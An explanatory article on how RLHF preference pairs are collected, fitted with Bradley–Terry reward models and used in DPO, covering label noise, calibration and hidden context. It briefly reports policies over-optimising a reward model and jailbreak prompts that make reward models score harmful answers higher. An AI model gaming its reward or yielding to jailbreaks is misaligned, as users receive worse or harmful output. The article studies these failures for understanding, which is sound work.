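# How preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback is collected, used and audited

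## What is a preference pair, and what does RLHF do with it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Each judgement is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers collect tens of thousands of these pairs or more and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would pick. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where good work is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, most people can tell which of two answers is more helpful, though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer.

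The modern form of the method began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and trained the agent on their choices. OpenAI then applied the method to text, first for summaries and later for InstructGPT, its 2022 version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Anthropic used it the same year to train a general assistant.

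A language model goes through two stages of training before RLHF. Pretraining trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example responses that people have written, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, a system that picks actions is called a "policy", and the language model is called the policy during RLHF because it picks responses.

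### One pair, from prompt to policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They include one comparison on which their annotators, the people they paid to judge summaries, disagreed. The prompt is a post by a woman planning her wedding. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help her look at dresses on Friday. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. The fine-tuned model produced two summaries. In summary A, she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all and doubts that her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law.

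The annotators' instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with the essence of the post first and accuracy third, but give no fixed rule for trading them off. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers commented that A is inaccurate, because the woman never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but misses the general point of the post. They picked this case by hand from ten, so it isn't typical. Still, disagreement was common. Annotators agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, whereas choosing at random would give 50%.

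Most comparisons in that project went to only one annotator. If this pair had been one of them, the stored record would hold the post, with summary A as chosen and summary B as rejected, or the reverse if the annotator had been one of the three who preferred B. Christiano and colleagues used a slightly richer record, which held the two clips and a split of the preference between them, all on one side for a clear choice and half and half for a tie. They left out pairs that the person couldn't compare. The split could in principle record a vote of four to three, but they collected only one judgement per pair.

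The reward model takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. Training on the stored record pushes the number for A above the number for B. The gap between them represents the log odds that an annotator would choose A, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that exactly matched the seven annotators' 4–3 split would put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 4/3, or about 0.29. But the record doesn't show the split and looks the same as a unanimous choice, so mostly the other pairs in the dataset keep the gap from growing well past 0.29.

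In the last step, the policy is trained, but not on summaries A and B. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a new response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early work) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes separate datasets for each stage of InstructGPT's training: about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked responses for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the reinforcement learning. The wedding-dress judgement therefore affects the policy only by slightly changing the reward model's scores. For example, a summary of an unrelated post might score a little higher because it covers more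 of the story, despite a small inaccuracy.

### What the training maximises

The objective for this last step, in the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, is

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\phi}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_{\theta}(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\phi}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi_{\phi}$ generates to it, $r_{\theta}(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model where training started. Training changes only the policy's parameters, $\phi$, and the reward model stays fixed.

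The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses over many prompts. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The fraction is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and the average of its logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely is penalized by $2.3\beta$, which at $\beta = 0.05$ is about 0.12 points of score, less than half of the 0.29 that would separate summaries A and B.

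Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the policy's writing close to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be reliable. Without the penalty, the policy tends to over-optimise, meaning that its score keeps rising while its real quality falls. With the same starting model and reward model, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 raised their policy's final KL divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF had lowered its results on some standard language benchmarks.

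### Why people compare and don't score

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores, such as marks out of ten, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Some evidence for this already existed outside machine learning proper. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested both kinds of question on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and found that comparisons were less noisy per judgement and typically faster to collect. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points to calibration as a problem with scores, since some evaluators mark generously, others conservatively, and the same person's habits shift over time. If one annotator's 7 is another's 5, a model fitted to the marks partly learns the annotators' marking habits. A comparison cancels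 out most of this effect because the same person judges both responses.

The price is information. A comparison usually carries less of it than a score, so comparing pays off only where it is sufficiently less noisy, and both of those papers treat the choice as a trade-off that can go either way. Christiano and colleagues' own test came out mixed too. On simulated robotics, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores, while on Atari games neither consistently won. (That test used exact scores from the environment, so it measured which target is easier to learn from and says nothing about human consistency.)

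Developers can also collect scores and turn them into comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one common method, which takes the highest-rated response to a prompt as chosen and pairs it with a random lower-rated one. The resulting data may differ from comparisons collected directly. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tested for this difference in six crowdsourcing experiments and found clearer evidence of it in subjective tasks, such as judging taglines or search results. However, the evidence was measured by p-values, which depend on sample size as well as the size of the difference, and the experiments ranged from 388 to 1,000 responses. The results are therefore at most weak evidence that the difference is larger in subjective tasks.

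### From a graded judgement to a binary label

Annotators often give more than a bare choice. The usual formats all end up as the same kind of record:

| What the annotator gives | How it becomes a preference pair | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle | 1 and 2 make A the chosen response, 4 and 5 make it B; a 3 has no winner, so developers drop it or store it as half and half | Strength of preference, and often the ties |
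| 8-point scale with no middle | 1 to 4 make A the chosen response, 5 to 8 make it B | Strength, and the fact that a 4 or a 5 may be close to a coin toss |
| Ranking of several responses | Every possible pair from the list becomes a record | The distances between neighbours in the ranking |
| Separate rating for each response | The higher-rated response becomes the chosen one | Whether both were good or both were bad |

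In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recorded the strength of each preference for Anthropic's assistant, but used it only to discard comparisons with the weakest grade. They treated the rest as binary and weighted them equally. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses, which give between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

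A binary label records which response was preferred but not by how much. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that the same label fits two excellent responses, two poor ones, or one of each, and proposes also storing the gap between their ratings. It proves that this makes learning much faster if the ratings reflect the same underlying reward as the choices. The calibration problem above is a reason to doubt that they fully do, though the paper's guarantees allow for some noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) keeps the grades and has the reward model learn the thresholds between them. On held-out data, the model's predictions were within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) instead asks people how much they would pay to get the better response.

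*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) still describes existing methods as working predominantly on pairwise human labels, although a ranking yields more information from one annotation. Weak preferences may also be worth keeping, although Bai and colleagues filtered them out. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped their reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

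### "Chosen" means better than the other one

The chosen response is the one that a single reader preferred to one or a few alternatives. Lambert points out that it is often not correct in any wider sense, and that all the responses offered may be wrong. Summary A is a small example. Bai and colleagues report a clearer one. They told annotators that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model fitted to those choices may learn to score a response with a dead link above one with no link.

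The label also depends on the annotator. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than "human values" at large. Their annotators, a team of about 40 contractors, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In Bai and colleagues' project, annotators and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. *Lecture 8*, from the lectures that accompany Lambert's book, lists what goes into the single number that a reward model returns: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the on-screen interface.

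### Data that change with the policy, and data as a record

A static dataset is a set of preference pairs that developers collect once and don't refresh as the policy changes. Developers can instead work in rounds, each of which involves sampling responses, judging them, refitting the reward model, retraining the policy and evaluating it. On-policy data are pairs whose responses come from the current policy or a recent version of it. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a much older version, another developer's model or a human writer. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "on-policy" refers more strictly to data from the most recent form of the policy, but Lambert notes that the looser sense is normal for preference data. On-policy pairs can become off-policy as the policy changes. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on every label they had so far, so several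 policies later the training data still included comparisons between summaries from their first fine-tuned model, which were on-policy when collected.

A pair's label can come from a language model or a rule instead of a person, and the pair is then called a synthetic preference. A language model prompted to pick the better response is called an AI judge.

Preference data are used for training, and afterwards they remain as a record of what the developers asked for and what the annotators picked. This record makes it possible to audit a training process, which means inspecting the data, the reward model or the surrounding records to find out what the process rewarded and why. Outsiders can rarely do this because, according to Lambert, no open model had, as of 2026, been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

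The pairs alone may not be enough for an audit. In the harm part of Bai and colleagues' project, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses, producing about 44,000 comparisons. An auditor who could see which responses they picked, but not the question they were asked, would mistake the more harmful response for the preferred one in every pair.

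## How is a reward model fitted to preference pairs?

Fitting a reward model is ordinary supervised learning, like training a spam filter on emails that people have already sorted. Each example is a preference pair, labelled with the response the annotator chose. Training adjusts the model to predict these labels as well as it can, and reinforcement learning starts only afterwards. The model learns only from the texts and the labels, so if it were trained on Anthropic's harm comparisons as they stand, in which annotators chose the more harmful response, it would score harmful responses above harmless ones.

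### From language model to scorer

Developers start from a language model that has gone through pretraining and usually supervised fine-tuning. The network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with one that turns the hidden state into a single number. The code, which Lambert prints in full in *Lecture 2*, runs the prompt and the response through the network and reads off the number at the final token, because only the hidden state there covers the whole response.

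Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write the new layer as

$$r_{\eta}(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\eta$ is a list of weights of the same length (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 for the largest GPT-3). If $\phi$ stayed fixed, training would only have to find $\eta$, and the whole task would be logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In practice training adjusts the rest of the network too, so $\phi$ changes along with the weights.

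### The probability and the loss

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and can describe any contest between two items. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i>0$, and $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ allows the scores $r$ to be any number, positive or negative, which suits a neural network. With $y^{+}$ for the chosen response and $y^{-}$ for the rejected one,

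$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y^{+})}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y^{+})}+e^{r_\theta(x,y^{-})}}=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\theta$ stands for everything in the network that training can change. The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_\theta(x,y^{+})}$.

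Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.0 higher than the rejected one. It then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss on that pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would give that choice a probability of 0.269 and a loss of 1.313. A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.693 whichever one the annotator picks.

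Gradient descent changes $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the loss. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\bigl[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^{+})-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^{-})\bigr]$$

Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected response being preferred. In the example above, that probability is 0.269 with the original label and 0.731 with the reversed one. When the chosen response already scores 5 points higher, it is only 0.007. Late in training, most of the change therefore comes from pairs on which the model and the annotator disagree, and some of those disagreements will be the annotator's mistakes.

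For a pair that appears once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Training therefore keeps widening the gap unless other pairs pull the scores the opposite way or training ends early. This is one reason developers typically go through the data only once, as Lambert notes.

### A prediction to check

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to a third response, C, in 7 of 10. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is the log odds, $\ln(8/2)=1.386$, and between B and C it is $\ln(7/3)=0.847$. Gaps add up, so A must be 2.234 ahead of C, which gives a probability of 0.903 that annotators will choose A over C. Developers can test this prediction by collecting those comparisons.

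Ten judgements per pair are too few for this check, since a response with a true win rate of only 65% still wins eight or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. A few hundred judgements per pair would make the check informative. If A beat C only 60% of the time in a sample that large, a single score per response would poorly describe what these annotators want.

Real datasets rarely allow the check, because most pairs have only one judgement. The network instead has to learn features that recur across thousands of prompts, and developers test it on pairs they kept out of training.

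### InstructGPT's reward model

Annotators wrote 6,623 of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and customers typed the other 26,584 into OpenAI's test interface. For each prompt, an annotator rated every response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked the responses from best to worst. The training loss used only the rankings, excluding ties. When labelling training data, the annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model was fitted to different priorities from those used to judge the policy.

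The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train the 175-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable and it required far more compute to run.

The researchers asked for rankings to save the annotators' time, and the overfitting described earlier came from the overlap between pairs. In a ranking of nine, each response takes part in eight pairs, so shuffled pairs update the model on the same text eight separate times in what is nominally a single pass. Keeping a ranking's pairs together in one batch avoids this, and the loss for the ranking is the average over its pairs:

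$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+},y^{-})\sim D}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, $D$ is the dataset of comparisons and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The model now scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair, which also takes much less compute. Accuracy on held-out data improved considerably.

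The researchers tested whether the reward model had merely learned its own annotators' tastes by splitting the annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. (The paper's appendix swaps these figures, but the main text is clear about which is which.) The drop of under three points suggests that most of what the model learned was common to the annotators. However, all five groups came from one pool that OpenAI had hired and screened, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would predict anyone else's choices.

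### How disagreement limits accuracy

An accuracy of 72% sounds poor for a model that a much larger one will be trained to please. But the labels are noisy, as the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators shows, and a reward model can't predict noise. (A separate group of annotators, which hadn't taken the screening test and had supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3% of comparisons.)

Agreement puts a limit on accuracy, and simple assumptions show roughly where. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and every annotator finds it with the same probability $q$, with errors that are independent and equally likely in both directions. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

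$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.84$$

A reward model that always predicted the right answer would still match a given annotator's label only 84% of the time. By this estimate, InstructGPT's reward model was about 12 percentage points below the best possible score.

The 84% ceiling depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and that the other 54% are coin tosses. Agreement is still 73%, since 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, but no model can do better than 73% either, in which case the reward model was practically perfect. The true ceiling is presumably somewhere in between, because the summarisation data held both near-ties like the wedding post and much clearer cases. The same agreement rate is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%, and narrowing that range would require several judgements on each of many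 pairs.

Neither calculation accounts for errors that annotators share. If a confident tone misleads most of them, they agree with each other and the reward model learns to predict their choices, so both agreement and accuracy go up.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores. Take a response that annotators would truly prefer 90% of the time, and flip 20% of the labels at random. The recorded preference becomes

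$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74$$

The fitted gap falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$. The preferred response still scores higher, as it would for any flip rate below 50%. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences. With a fifth of the labels flipped, no response can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, so no gap measured on enough data can exceed 1.39. A 99% preference should give a gap of 4.6 but gives 1.35, only slightly more than the 1.05 for a 90% preference.

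Noise can make the check with three responses fail even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. If A beats B and B beats C with a true probability of 0.9 each, A should beat C 98.8% of the time. When 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded rates fall to 74% for each of the first two pairs and 79% for A over C. But a model fitted to the two 74% rates predicts 89% for A over C. A failed prediction could therefore mean that one score per response is too simple, or just that the annotators were careless.

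A uniform flip rate is a simplification. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, relative to random answering. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Removing a few careless people would therefore probably leave much of the noise.

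### Can the scores be read as probabilities?

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often annotators choose each response. Among held-out pairs where it gives one response a 73% chance of being chosen, annotators should choose that response about 73% of the time. Accuracy doesn't test this, because it depends only on which response scores higher. If every score doubled, accuracy would stay the same, but a gap of 1.0 between two responses' scores would become 2.0, and the predicted probability would rise from 73% to 88%.

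The size of the scores affects the reinforcement learning that follows. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. An overconfident reward model therefore effectively weakens the penalty, even though $\beta$ stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by the behaviour it leads to, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

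In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and they propose an alternative objective that works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers. Order is enough if developers only want to pick the best of several responses to a prompt. But training with a KL penalty trades reward score against divergence, so stretching the reward scale in some places and squeezing it in others will change the policy even if the responses stay in the same order.

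Even in a perfectly calibrated reward model, only the gap between two scores corresponds to a probability, so a single score of 2.3 isn't the probability of anything. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), uses that need real confidence levels, such as blocking unsafe responses, require an extra calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests calibration on a harder task, picking the correct response out of four. It plots only the ten best-calibrated of the Bradley–Terry reward models it evaluated, so the plot shows better calibration than is typical of those models.

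### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the responses their annotators wrote averaged 0.

That shift sets one constant for the whole model, but the loss also leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if every response to one prompt gained 5 points and every response to another lost 3. This doesn't affect reinforcement learning much, because the policy can't choose its prompts, but it becomes a problem when developers compare scores across prompts. Lambert describes a way of selecting training data in which developers pool all the scored responses and keep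 the highest-scoring ones. In his example with five prompts, one prompt gets two responses into the top five and another gets none. He warns that this method favours easy prompts, and part of the difference between prompts could also come from offsets that the preference data doesn't constrain.

Fitting a reward model can't establish why annotators chose as they did. If the chosen response in every pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one, a reward model that puts all its weight on accuracy gives every pair a score gap of 1.0. So does one that puts all its weight on length, and so does an even mixture. All of these models have a loss of 0.313 on every pair, and held-out pairs of the same kind can't distinguish them. The models disagree only when a short, accurate response is compared with a long, inaccurate one, which the policy may well produce later. More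 generally, Liu, Shi and Sun show that the data identify only those directions of $\eta$ that affect score differences. In real data, accuracy and length aren't perfectly correlated, but where they are strongly correlated, there is little evidence for telling their effects apart.

### Cycles and mixed populations

If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a single score per response therefore rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One person can have such preferences if a different quality decides each comparison. A group can have them even if every member is perfectly consistent:

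- the first annotator ranks A above B above C
- the second ranks B above C above A
- the third ranks C above A above B

Suppose two of three annotators prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair will be preferred. The reward model's output would be the same if the annotators were indifferent between the responses.

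*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score, and comparing the lists with a rule that allows cycles, such as A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Trained on cyclic preferences, this model predicted almost all of them correctly. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size did much worse, because single scores can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and the result doesn't show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data, which determines whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

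Mixed populations of annotators are probably the more practical problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions applied. It proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The ranking therefore depends on how many people prefer a response and largely ignores how strongly they prefer it.

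Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it then adds an average of 1.2 units per user. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted score for including it is 1.39 lower, and the policy learns to omit it. A model fitted to honest ratings on a common scale would score including it higher, although Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

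The two approaches often agree. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average value. Otherwise that ranking isn't guaranteed, and the paper proves that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on Anthropic's published comparisons. Annotators had labelled half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves can't see which question each label answers. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response got the higher score:

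| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model avoided most of the harmful responses, but far fewer than the harmlessness model did, because a jailbroken answer is often very helpful. The researchers then trained a model that returns a spread of possible scores for each response. The spread was wider on the combined data, so the model detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness even though the data didn't label it. Ranking responses by the low end of their spread cut the combined model's failure rate from 25.1% to 13.4% in the better variant, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

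Identifying the groups of annotators behind a dataset is harder than noticing that annotators disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. InstructGPT's annotators produced such rankings, but the loss treated each ranking as a set of separate pairs, so any information it held about types of annotator went unused. Recording who made each choice would be another way to identify the groups.

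### Other kinds of reward model

All of the models so far learn from pairs and treat a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the standard loss for this, and Meta's Llama 2 tried a remedy. Its loss subtracts a margin $m$ that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

In Lambert's example, the two responses are rated 5 and 2, so the margin $m$ is 3. A score gap of 1.0 then gives a loss of 2.127, compared with 0.313 without the margin, and the gap must reach 4.0 to bring the loss back down to 0.313. Training with the margin produces larger score gaps for strong preferences, but the gap no longer equals the log odds, so developers can't convert it to a probability with the usual formula. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

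One possible reason is that strength ratings are less informative than they seem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia, by comparing some annotators' judgements with the choice of a held-out annotator. The held-out annotator agreed with strong judgements more often than with weak ones, but only by 3.65 percentage points. If agreement is around 75%, that difference justifies an extra reward gap of roughly 0.2, far less than a margin of 3. The test needed a held-out annotator because comparing the combined labels with the judgements that produced them gave 100% agreement at every strength, which could not show whether strong ratings were more reliable.

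Pointwise models learn from a label on each response, such as a rating or a mark for correct or incorrect, rather than from pairs. For mathematics and code, where answers can often be checked, developers train outcome reward models, which give a probability of correctness at every token of a response. Their outputs have a meaningful zero point, so they can be compared across prompts. But the labels must mean the same thing from one response to the next, which is easy to ensure for arithmetic but hard for summaries. Lambert warns that some papers also use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, which is still pairwise and returns one score with no fixed zero.

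A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and gives its verdict as text. The simplest version is the AI judge from the previous section, prompted to give an explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. It needs no preference pairs for training and provides a written explanation, though the explanation may not be what produced the verdict. According to Lambert, such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but developers use them widely because they are cheaper to set up.

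| Type | Learns from | Returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (Bradley–Terry) | Which response was chosen | One score, meaningful only as a gap | Ignores strength of preference |
| Pairwise with margin | The choice and its strength | One score, with wider gaps for strong preferences | Gaps are no longer log odds |
| Pointwise | A label on each response | A rating or a probability of correctness | Needs labels on a common scale |
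| Generative | A written prompt, sometimes with further training | A verdict in words | Tends to score lower on reward-model benchmarks |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a probability distribution over quality and shows that the standard Bradley–Terry model is a special case under certain assumptions about that distribution. Bradley–Terry is therefore one choice among many. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and is still used.

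### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss but trains the policy on them directly. It starts from the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, with the starting model now written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a given prompt and reward function, that objective has an exact solution:

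$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it's a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

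$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and disappears from the gap between them. It is an offset of exactly the kind that comparisons can't determine. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, gives

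$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626. A gap of 1.0 would require the ratio between the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. Small changes to each token can produce this growth, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the change fell entirely on a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token would need to become about 5% more likely.

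DPO is simpler to run because developers don't need to fit a separate reward model or sample new responses during training. But it uses the same loss, so it has the same problems described above: flipped labels shrink the gaps, majorities outvote minorities who care more, and the reasons for each choice are missing.

DPO also leaves no separate reward model. An auditor who has the trained policy, the starting model and $\beta$ can compute an implied score for any response from the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it, but that score is only a restatement of how the policy changed. In two-stage RLHF, an auditor can check the policy's behavior against the reward model's scores and find a mismatch. After DPO that check isn't possible, and the preference pairs are the only separate record of what the training rewarded.

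## How did preference collection move from one-off datasets to repeated rounds?

The 2017 experiments that started modern RLHF gathered comparisons throughout training, and so did OpenAI's first attempt with language models. Static datasets became common only afterwards, though a common account puts them first. Developers turned to them partly because live collection had proved so hard to run. Large developers later compromised by collecting new data in rounds, one batch at a time.

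### Live collection in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time, none of which had to wait for the others to finish. An agent played and learned from the current reward model, a program picked pairs of clips from the agent's play and sent them to a person, and the reward model trained on the person's answers.

Most of the labelling happened early. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the labelling rate then fell in proportion to

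$$\frac{2\times 10^{6}}{T+2\times 10^{6}}$$

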